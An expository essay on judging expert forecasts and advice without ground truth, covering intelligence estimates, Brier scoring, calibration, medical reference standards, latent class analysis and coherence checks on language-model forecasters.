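# Evaluating expert written judgments when the truth is missing or delayed

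## Why some expert judgments cannot be checked against the truth

A written analytic judgment is a conclusion about a question of fact or action, with stated reasons. Intelligence officers, policy advisers and medical specialists produce such judgments, and the people who rely on them want to know which ones to trust. The obvious test is to compare the conclusion with the ground truth, meaning the fact or outcome that would show whether it is right. Weather forecasts can be checked this way every day. For much expert writing, though, the ground truth becomes available only years later or never, so evaluators instead consider whether the expert is consistent, whether other experts agree, whether the reasoning is coherent and whether readers find it convincing. Evidence can partly settle how well these qualities indicate accuracy, but whether some of them matter regardless of accuracy is a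 separate question.

### Three judgments

On 19 September 1962, the United States Intelligence Board issued an estimate of what the Soviet Union meant to do in Cuba, where Soviet arms deliveries were rising steeply. The estimators thought the Soviets were unlikely to put strategic missiles on the island, because doing so would break with Soviet practice and might provoke an American attack. Aerial photographs taken on 14 October proved them wrong. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) is an insider's account by Sherman Kent, who chaired the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the work.

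The policy example is invented but ordinary. An adviser writes a brief urging a city council to charge drivers who enter the center at rush hour. The adviser argues that the charge will reduce traffic and that the money can pay for buses.

The third author, also invented, is a urologist writing to a man whose prostate cancer looks low-risk and has not spread. The urologist recommends regular monitoring rather than immediate surgery or radiotherapy, because few men in this position die of the cancer within fifteen years and treatment can do lasting harm.

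### How the truth goes missing

Sometimes the truth takes years to emerge, and by then it fits a slightly different question from the one a patient is asking. The urologist can draw on ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After a median of fifteen years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the monitored men, 2.2% of the surgery group and 2.9% of the radiotherapy group, differences that chance could easily produce. The cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitored men, 4.7% of the surgery group and 5.0% of the radiotherapy group. But *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cautions against applying these figures directly to a low-risk patient today. Over a third of the participants had riskier cancers, and the trial's doctors did not have the MRI-based assessment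 that now helps decide who is suitable for monitoring.

British intelligence faced this problem in 1951, when the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for the government, had 36 of its own papers on Communist intentions reviewed. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, reports that 25 were judged "proved correct", three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". A March 1950 paper on the likelihood of war with the Soviet Union had such an open time frame that it could have applied to the rest of the Cold War. The committee had also missed both the Berlin blockade and the North Korean attack on the South, but the tally did not count these failures because it covered only written judgments.

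Other truths exist but stay secret. Kent observes that some Soviet official knew exactly how many Bison bombers the country had. American analysts had to estimate the number, and the CIA and the Air Force still disagreed about it. Kent distinguishes such secrets from things no one alive knows, such as a decision a government has not yet made. To illustrate the second kind, he suggests asking people about their plans for next year's holiday, writing down the answers, and asking again in a year. An assessment of a leader's intentions may concern either kind of unknown, and the analyst may be unable to tell which. In the Cuban case, the answer already existed because the Soviets had made their decision months earlier.

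Advice about what to do is also hard to check because only the chosen option's outcome can be observed. If the council adopts the charge, nobody can see the same city in the same year without it. If the patient chooses monitoring, nobody can see how he would have fared after surgery. A randomized trial gives valuable evidence about the average difference between groups, but it cannot show what surgery would have done for this patient.

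In intensive care, doctors withdraw life support from comatose patients when they expect no recovery, and no one can then observe whether the patient would have woken with continued treatment. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients treated at one center after cardiac arrest. They classed 1,431 outcomes as uncertain because the patients had died after withdrawal of life support, or of organ failure or another arrest when doctors might already have been limiting treatment. Thirty-eight specialists, three or four to a case, reviewed the records and estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive had treatment continued. At least one reviewer put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases, but at 10% or more in only 203. All the reviewers of a case put it at 1% or more in only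 227. In the other 686 of the 913 cases, reviewers disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%, and no later event can show who was right.

With the same patients, a judgment can produce its own confirmation. Suppose doctors believe that a certain clinical sign rules out recovery. They withdraw support from patients who show it, the patients die, and the deaths strengthen the belief. A warning can instead make itself look wrong. Riehle recounts that General Martin Herem, on taking command of the Estonian Defense Forces, told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job description. If intelligence officers warn of an attack, the army mobilizes, which may deter the enemy and make the warning look like a false alarm.

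Some judgments cannot be checked because their wording is too vague. In March 1951, American estimators called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked what odds they had meant. Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, while the official had assumed far lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the sentence, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. Whatever the Soviets did next, each of them could have claimed to be right. Of the problems listed here, this is the only one that writers can largely fix themselves, though when Kent drew up a table matching phrases to numerical odds, colleagues he called the "poets" resisted it. Many forecasts are still clear enough to check. Riehle cites a study of Canadian intelligence forecasts by David Mandel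 and Alan Barnes in which about 80% were clear enough to score.

Finally, part of a recommendation may be a value judgment that cannot be checked against any fact. The ProtecT patients on monitoring had more metastases, while the treated men had distinct urinary, sexual and bowel effects. How much of one risk a man should accept to avoid the other depends on what he cares about. Two council members could agree on every consequence of the traffic charge and still disagree about whether it is fair to a cleaner who cannot change her shift.

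### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is how close judgments come to the ground truth. It is easy to measure when the conclusion is yes or no. But most careful conclusions are probabilities, and a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is never simply right or wrong about a single event.

The usual tool comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened. For an event that either occurs or does not, the common modern form of the Brier score is

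(f − o)²

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and evaluators average the score over many forecasts. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, since the gap is 0.2, and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25. Brier's own formula adds up the errors for every possible outcome and so runs from 0 to 2; for yes-or-no events it gives exactly twice the modern figure, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* works out, and anyone comparing scores across studies has to check which version the researchers used.

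Now take a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance, and suppose 10% is exactly right. One time in ten the event happens anyway and the forecaster scores 0.81, which looks dreadful. A reckless colleague who said 80% scores 0.04 on the same occasion. The arithmetic of averages puts this right. If the real chance is p, the expected score of a forecast f is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the unpredictability of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when f equals p. So on events with a 10% chance, the careful forecaster averages 0.09 and the reckless one 0.58. Forecasters therefore do best by stating what they really believe, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

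Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, compare the problem to poker. A player who is bad at odds will win some hands, but over enough hands the bad judgment becomes obvious. The number of hands needed depends on how far apart the players are in skill. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to events that really have a 10% chance, and another gives 30%. The worse forecaster scores better 10% of the time on a single event, about 4% of the time over twenty independent events, and less than 0.1% of the time over a hundred.

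The Cuban estimate is only one forecast. On Kent's own scale, "unlikely" meant roughly one chance in four, so the estimate would score 0.56 once the photographs came in. That is a bad score, but it can't show whether the board had misread Khrushchev or had the odds about right and was unlucky.

A low average Brier score combines two virtues. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out a standard way of splitting the average score:

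uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Here uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always quoting the overall frequency. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the difference between calibration and discrimination with a place where it rains one day in ten. A forecaster who announces a 10% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones, and gets an average score of 0.09. A second forecaster might say 50% on twenty days out of a hundred, ten of them wet, and 0% on the other eighty, all dry. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, but discrimination lowers the average score by 0.04, to 0.05.

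Many intelligence professionals have doubted that any of this applies to them. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, tried to work out a "batting average" for national estimates and, as Riehle relates, found it impossible. One common objection is that every intelligence question is unique, so no frequencies exist to compare against. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the aim is to learn about the analysts, and that the analysts' judgment matters precisely because the questions do not repeat; if they did, one could read the odds off past results. I

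t is a good reply, with two limits. Scores are comparable only across questions of similar difficulty: the best possible forecaster of coin tosses averages 0.25, and the best possible forecaster of whether the top card in a shuffled deck is an ace averages about 0.07. And the questions that evaluators can mark are not a fair sample of those that matter. CIA reviewers in the 1950s found that judgments about political decisions were less likely to be accurate than judgments about physical things like missile ranges, or more often impossible to mark at all. A good record on the markable questions may flatter an analyst whose main job is the other sort.

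### Reliability and validity

When evaluators cannot measure accuracy, they need to know the reliability and validity of whatever they measure instead. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent evaluations of the same text agree. Validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures what its users want it to measure.

People can agree perfectly on a measure that has little to do with good judgment. Two clerks who count the words in a urologist's letter will get the same number every time, but that number is close to worthless as a measure of the urologist's judgment. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 55,000 probability forecasts with written reasons from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that the length of the reasons was essentially unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast.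 Yet in the part of the data that human readers had rated for quality, the square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with the average rating. Readers who all favor long answers will agree with one another partly for that reason, and their agreement can be mistaken for insight.

The cardiac arrest study by Elmer and colleagues tested reliability and accuracy separately. To test reliability, they showed the same specialists 34 cases a second time, at least a year later, without telling them the cases were repeats. To test accuracy, they included 30 patients who had recovered and hid the outcome from the specialists. Because all 30 did well, the accuracy test can reveal specialists who are too pessimistic but not those who are too optimistic.

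### True, well supported, useful

People who call an expert's report "good" may mean that its conclusion is true, that its reasons support the conclusion, or that the text is useful to its reader. Reports often meet some of these standards but not others.

The Cuban conclusion was false, but Kent defends the reasoning behind it. The CIA's Inspector General later picked out eight ground reports that might have pointed to the missiles. Kent grants that two or three of them should have given the analysts pause, but none had arrived by 19 September, and the record of Soviet caution suggested otherwise. Kent thinks the board went wrong because it could not believe that Khrushchev would make such a mistake. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, draws the less comfortable lesson that being aware of mental traps is not enough. Kent may well be right about the evidence, but almost any author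 of a failed forecast can defend it this way, which is a reason to have somebody else judge the reasoning, preferably before the outcome is known. Luck can also make a conclusion true when the reasons for it are terrible.

In an American estimate of October 1990, analysts forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within a year and break up amid severe ethnic violence. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence in June 1991, and war followed. Riehle judges the estimate accurate and well written, but notes that it had little effect on American policy. Officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and disliked the conclusion, and the analysts had suggested almost nothing that officials could do about it. It is open to argument whether this counts against the estimate or its readers. The gap between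 accuracy and usefulness is an old complaint. Brier mentions, as one of the main objections to scoring weather forecasts at all, that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful.

### Stand-in targets

A stand-in target is a property, such as the quality of reasoning, that people evaluate in place of accuracy. In 2021, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, asked researchers for ways to measure the quality of reasoning in analytic reports, including reports where the ground truth "is not known and may never be known". It also asked how each method would distinguish good reasoning from good writing, which is a question about validity.

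A stand-in for the truth can matter for two reasons. It may be evidence, as when clear reasoning suggests that a conclusion is likely to be true. That is an empirical claim, and it can be false, as it is for word count. A stand-in can also be a goal in itself. A patient choosing between monitoring and surgery needs an explanation he can follow, because the choice depends partly on his own values, and he would need it even if clear explainers were no more accurate than unclear ones.

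US intelligence agencies grade their analyses against official standards of craft, but the graders generally skip the standard on accuracy because it is hard to judge. Friedman and Zeckhauser think it is reasonable to expect better craft to improve accuracy, but they stress that analysts could follow the standards well and still be wrong. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who call this a massive institutional bet on an untested theory of good judgment.

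Grades given to written judgments may turn out to be a good stand-in for accuracy, but checking this requires at least comparing them with outcomes in cases where the outcomes are known. A hospital that only wants its urologists to write letters patients can understand doesn't need such a study, but it would need one if it began choosing urologists by the clarity of their letters, on the theory that clear writers are better judges of cancer.

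## Recovering a truth to score against

Finding judgments with known outcomes can take a lot of work. Old intelligence reports may contain forecasts that events have since settled, but someone has to extract them and look up what happened. Long-range political forecasts can eventually be checked, and doctors can sometimes piece together a diagnosis that no single test supplies. The resulting answer keys contain errors and gaps, which can make experts look better or worse than they are.

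### Scoring intelligence reports after the fact

The Canadian study that Riehle cites, Mandel and Barnes's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), is the fullest attempt to score real intelligence reports. It covers reports that fifteen analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011 for the Middle East and Africa division of the government's strategic assessment unit. Of the 3,881 judgments in those reports, about a quarter explained past or current events, and 15% were conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". The remaining 2,315 were unconditional forecasts.

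In its internal drafts, the division put a number beside its forecasts, on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10, and left the numbers out of the finished reports. Researchers therefore didn't have to guess what "likely" meant, as they usually do when scoring old reports. "Very unlikely" was 1 in 10 and "almost certain" was 9 in 10. Words such as "could" and "might" got no number because they were too vague, which removed 372 forecasts. Two experts from outside the division then looked up what had happened. For another 381 forecasts, they could not clearly say whether the event had occurred. Both marked the same 50 forecasts as a check and agreed on 90% of them. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained, about 65% of the plain forecasts and 39% of all the judgments.

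The analysts did very well, with an average Brier score of 0.074, against 0.240 for always quoting the overall frequency. Discrimination lowered the score by 0.182, and miscalibration raised it by only 0.016. Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence. Events that the analysts rated as likely happened more often than their numbers implied, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on the hard questions and the ones that mattered most for policy. Mandel and Barnes found that relabeling the scale, for example by reading 7.5 in 10 as 9 in 10, cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they chose the new labels using the same forecasts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new forecasts.

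The forecasts Mandel and Barnes left out might have been worse than the ones they scored. When they put the ambiguous outcomes back in with partial values, the average score rose to 0.090. Treating the vaguely worded forecasts as 50% gave 0.097, but this check is weaker than it looks because a forecast of 50% can never be badly wrong, whereas a minister who read "might" as a serious warning could have been. Still, to overturn the result by raising the average for all 2,315 forecasts to 0.240, the 801 unscored ones would have to average about 0.55, more than twice the score for answering 50% to everything.

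The follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), was larger, with 3,622 forecasts, but had more gaps. Mandel and Barnes translated the verbal probabilities into numbers themselves and could not do so for 1,609 forecasts (44%). The other 2,013 again showed very good calibration and discrimination, with the same underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes also checked whether the analysts had simply picked easy topics. The key judgments, a report's headline conclusions, scored as well as the rest. Forecasts close to 0% or 100% discriminated less well than more tentative ones, which would be unexpected if easy calls explained the good results.

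A good score of this kind means that the forecast was accurate as the analysts meant it, but a minister who interprets its probability words differently can still be misinformed. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reanalyzed the Canadian data and found that accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own interpretations of those words.

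Most published reports have no hidden numbers to recover. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to score them. Several readers wrote down the probability that a document's wording conveyed for each event, setting aside their own beliefs, and the team averaged their answers. Separate raters, who had not seen the document, researched whether the event had happened. The team tried this on twelve documents from the commercial publishers Stratfor and Jane's and on two US National Intelligence Estimates. The method did not always produce a score. According to a 2007 estimate on Iraq, Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in the north of the country. Three readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%. One rater then decided that it had happened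 and another that it hadn't, so the team had to drop the forecast.

Overall, though, the readers' answers correlated at about 0.7, and the raters settled 187 of the 237 events. The forecasts were far from the outcomes on average, and even the events that never happened had an average inferred probability of 0.52. Yet calibration was good, with observed frequencies about 11 points away from the inferred probabilities. Lehner and colleagues attribute this combination to authors skipping the obvious and preferring to describe things they think will happen, which put 61% of the inferred probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. Someone who publishes only 75% forecasts cannot get a low error score or show much discrimination, however good their judgment. Lehner and colleagues therefore trust calibration more. That seems fair for these documents, but good calibration alone doesn't show much skill, since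 a forecaster can achieve it by announcing a 10% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on about 10% of days.

Readers' own opinions can also influence the probabilities they infer from a report. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used this method to compare 41 intelligence reports with a prediction market, where US intelligence analysts traded shares in the answers to 99 questions drawn from the reports. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth by 0.114 on average. But the five analysts who inferred the reports' probabilities had to state their own forecasts first. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that they could not have put those forecasts aside, so the study really compared the market with five individual analysts. Each reader's own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the ones they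 inferred, and the average scores for the two sets correlated at 0.98 across the five readers.

Mandel is probably right that readers' own opinions affected the forecasts they inferred from the reports, but the correlations exaggerate how much. Informed readers and informed reports should agree fairly often because they are about the same world. The 0.98 comes from only five people, who answered different sets of questions, and a reader who drew hard questions would score badly on both personal and inferred forecasts. Stastny and Lehner's check compared people who had read the same report. A reader's personal forecast and inferred forecast fell on the same side of the average inference 61% of the time, compared with the 50% they would expect if opinions had no influence. The easy remedy is to use readers who have made no forecasts of their own.

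### Political forecasts that came due

Policy advisers often predict things many years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years out and found it difficult to learn much from past exercises. Many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge, and even when a forecast was precise, the facts needed to judge it could be hard to find.

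Philip Tetlock avoided the first problem by writing the questions himself and asking political experts for numbers. Most of the questions, which he reported on in a 2005 book, were about the next one to five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) summarize the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Experts forecasting in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of past rates on matters such as changes of leader and economic indicators. Commentators often exaggerate this into a finding that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts, which the data did not show.

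A few of the questions covered much longer periods. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether national borders would change. By 2022 the outcomes were known. The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" rows show the score a forecaster would have received by always giving the rate at which such changes actually happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

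| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. Everyone else gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage however far ahead they forecast, and errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast with time.

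This is real but limited evidence that some experts can forecast 25 years ahead. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the evidence that specialists can spot changes comes from three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also say they picked slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. And there was only one course of history to score against. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used them, so the specialists scored better. Had there been a nuclear war in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse (0.85, against 0.73 for the others), so we can't tell which group had the risk right.

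Waiting 25 years to score a forecast is rarely practical, so it would help if short-range accuracy showed whose long-range forecasts to trust. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that short-range skill was surprisingly consistent over time in a tournament where 743 people forecast 199 events over two years. It is less clear whether that skill carries over to distant questions. In Tetlock's data, the nuclear specialists were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, but that is one group on one topic.

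A later tournament, held in 2022, brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. Its 172 questions included some about the risk of global catastrophe by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions now have answers, and accuracy on these had almost no correlation with people's views of the long-range risks. Good and bad short-range forecasters currently hold similar views about those risks, so listening only to the good ones would hardly change the estimate. The forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so short-range skill may still help with long-range forecasting.

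An overall score can also hide differences between topics. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions, but superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the experts had given it 8.6%. When questions will not resolve for decades, some researchers score forecasters in the meantime by how well they predict one another's forecasts.

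### Diagnosis without a definitive test

Medical researchers call the answer key for a diagnosis the reference standard. Ideally it is a test that is almost never wrong, but for many conditions no such test exists, or it is too dangerous to give to everyone.

One substitute is an expert panel, in which several specialists read the patient's full record, including what happened later, and settle on a diagnosis by discussion or vote. Researchers do better to hide the original diagnosis from the panelists, who may otherwise go along with it. Hiding it does not help when the panelists and the original doctor learned the same mistaken rule in medical school.

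Researchers can also wait for the outcome. A tumor missed on a scan will often be found within a few years. But it may have started growing after the scan, in which case the original reading was right. Treatment also makes outcomes harder to interpret, since a patient who takes antibiotics for a suspected infection and recovers may never have had one. When the outcome is too far off, researchers sometimes use an earlier measurement instead, such as whether a tumor shrinks.

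Mistakes in the reference do not affect everyone equally. Suppose a reference gives the wrong yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 of 1,000 patients. A perfect diagnostician will disagree with it on exactly those 100 and appear 90% accurate. Now take a doctor who makes the same 100 mistakes as the reference, perhaps because both rely on the same scan. This doctor is really 90% accurate but appears 100% accurate. Another doctor also makes 100 mistakes, but they are unrelated to the reference's, so only about 10 fall on the same patients. This doctor appears 82% accurate. In general,

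apparent accuracy = 1 − r − d + 2b

where r is the reference's error rate, d is the doctor's, and b is the share of patients on whom both are wrong. A doctor who makes all the reference's mistakes and 100 more of their own appears 90% accurate, level with the perfect diagnostician.

Latent class analysis tries to do without a reference altogether. It treats the patient's true condition as hidden, or "latent", and works out which error rates would best explain how several imperfect tests agree and disagree. It normally assumes conditional independence: among patients who have the disease, one test's mistake says nothing about whether another test will also be mistaken, and the same holds among patients who don't have it. With three tests, the chance that all three come back positive is then

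π s₁s₂s₃ + (1 − π)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)

Here π is the share of patients with the disease, s is a test's sensitivity (its chance of a positive result in a sick patient) and c is its specificity (its chance of a negative result in a healthy one). Three tests can produce eight patterns of results, each with a formula like this. Because the eight frequencies must add up to one, only seven are independent, which is just enough for the seven unknowns. Two tests give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so researchers need extra information.

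It may seem odd that agreement alone can reveal accuracy, so here is a simpler version. Suppose each test is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients. Two tests with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong. If A is how often they agree, a little algebra gives

2A − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Suppose a scan and a blood test agree on 74% of patients, the scan and a physical examination on 66%, and the blood test and the examination on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve the scan and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, where a is the scan's accuracy, so if the scan beats chance, it is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for the blood test and 70% for the examination, without anyone knowing which patients were ill.

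Suppose the blood test and the examination tend to fail on the same people, for instance the very old. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but both are wrong on 15% of patients instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. They therefore agree on 80% of patients. The same calculation now estimates that the blood test is 97% accurate, the examination 82% and the scan 75%. The scan is the best test but ranks last because the other two often make the same mistakes. The researcher can't detect this problem from the agreement rates, since three accuracies can fit three rates exactly. With four or more tests, statisticians can check the fit and allow for shared errors, but models with different assumptions may fit about equally well and still give different accuracies. It is safer to choose tests that fail for different reasons and to get a definitive answer for at least some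 of the patients.

Lehner and colleagues applied the simplest form of this reasoning to their intelligence documents. Their raters agreed 79% of the time about whether an event had happened. If the raters were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 88% of the time, and correcting for their errors barely changed the calibration results. But raters who read the same news reports could well make the same mistakes. If both were wrong on the same 14.5% of events, 79% agreement would mean that each was right only 75% of the time.

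### Which judgments become checkable

Even when every known answer is correct, a score can mislead if the cases with known answers aren't representative of all cases. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men take a blood test for prostate cancer, and 100 of them have the disease. The test flags 60 of those 100, and also 90 of the 900 healthy men. Doctors biopsy everyone the test flags but only one in ten of the other 850, and the biopsies are always right. They find the 60 cancers that the test caught and about 4 of the 40 it missed. Among the men who had biopsies, the test seems to have caught 60 of 64 cancers, or 94%, but it caught only 60% of the cancers in the whole group.

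If the doctors chose the unflagged men at random, a researcher can fix this by counting each of them ten times. That correction isn't possible if the doctors chose the men who worried them and did not record why. The cardiac arrest study by Elmer and colleagues had a similar problem. The 30 patients whose recovery tested the specialists' judgments were necessarily patients whose doctors had not withdrawn life support too early. Specialists might judge these patients well and still be too pessimistic about the patients who looked worse.

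The adviser who recommends the traffic charge predicts that traffic will fall if the council adopts it. Mandel and Barnes left conditional judgments like this out of their scores, but they are the core of most policy advice. Anyone can check this one against traffic counts if the adviser says in advance how far traffic should fall and by when, and the council adopts the charge. Councils presumably do so more often where the charge looks promising, so an adviser's record would come mostly from favorable cities and could be a poor guide to the adviser's accuracy elsewhere.

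Researchers who write their own questions have a selection problem too. Tetlock and colleagues say the textbook solution is to sample randomly from all questions that bear on important debates, but that nobody knows how to define that set. They suggest that skeptics and optimists about forecasting each nominate hard but fair questions for the other side. That should at least stop either camp from choosing only questions that suit it.

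Intelligence analysts may write most vaguely when they are least sure, which would leave evaluators scoring mainly the forecasts that analysts felt surest about. The good scores for key judgments in the Canadian follow-up are some reassurance, but only about key judgments clear enough to score. About a quarter of the judgments in the first Canadian study were explanations, which forecasting scores don't cover. An analyst who is excellent at predicting coups may still be wrong about why the last one happened. A panel of experts could assess such explanations much as doctors assess a difficult diagnosis, but the panelists might well share the analyst's mistake.

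## Consistency as a sign of sound judgment

When no answer key is available, evaluators can still check whether one person's judgments are logically coherent, whether that person judges the same case the same way again, and whether different people agree. None of these kinds of consistency is the same as accuracy. Collins's blog post *Noise* gives the example of a bathroom scale. If the reading changes each time you step on, you know something is wrong even if you don't know your weight, but you can't tell from the readings if the scale always reads four kilograms too heavy.

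### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't. If the forecaster considers these fair prices for buying or selling bets, someone can sell them a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for $0.50 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The forecaster pays $1.10, gets back $1, and loses $0.10 either way. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the forecaster would lose money by selling both tickets instead. Statisticians call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities obeys the laws of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

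*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar of stakes, counting each $1 ticket as a dollar. In the example, the guaranteed profit is $0.10 on two tickets, or 0.05 per dollar. This is also how far each forecast is from the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45. So whatever the true probability is, at least one of the original forecasts is off by 0.05 or more.

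Moving to the coherent pair improves the average Brier score of the two forecasts from 0.205 to 0.2025 if the event occurs, and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if it doesn't. Incoherence therefore proves that some error was avoidable, but here correcting it helps far less than knowing more about the event might.

Written advice can be incoherent even if it contains no probabilities. Suppose 50,000 drivers enter the city center each day, and an adviser writes a brief proposing a $5 charge and predicting that a fifth of them will stay away. The charge should then raise $200,000 a day. If the adviser forecasts $250,000 in the same brief, a council member can spot the mistake without any traffic counts.

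A consistency test must compare judgments based on the same evidence. An analyst who raises a forecast after seeing new photographs has not contradicted the old one. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) also recommends testing coherence within a single role, since it is unclear whether probabilities given in different roles should match. An analyst assigned to argue the other side's case this week can reasonably write things that conflict with last week's assessment.

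### Testing forecasters before the outcome

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested whether more coherent forecasters are also more accurate. Their forecasters were language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can answer thousands of related questions in separate sessions with no memory of earlier answers. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. From these they built sets of logically related questions and checked the answers for consistency in ten ways, none of which requires knowing what happened.

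The table gives the correlation between each check's average violation and the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | What should hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
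| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
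| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The violation measure in the table is again a guaranteed profit, but against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For a forecaster who gives p to an event and q to its negation, it is

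−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The pair 0.6 and 0.5 scores about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses a total of 1 by 0.10, but scores 0.057. The logarithmic rule penalizes the second pair more because 1% and 11% are much further apart in odds than 50% and 60%. The overall correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66 with a second measure, based on how unlikely a coherent forecaster would be to give such answers by chance.

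These results are encouraging but rough. Each correlation is based on only about a dozen forecasters, and the best of the ten checks probably did well partly by luck. Better models may also be better at everything. The models' error rates on a college-level exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined.

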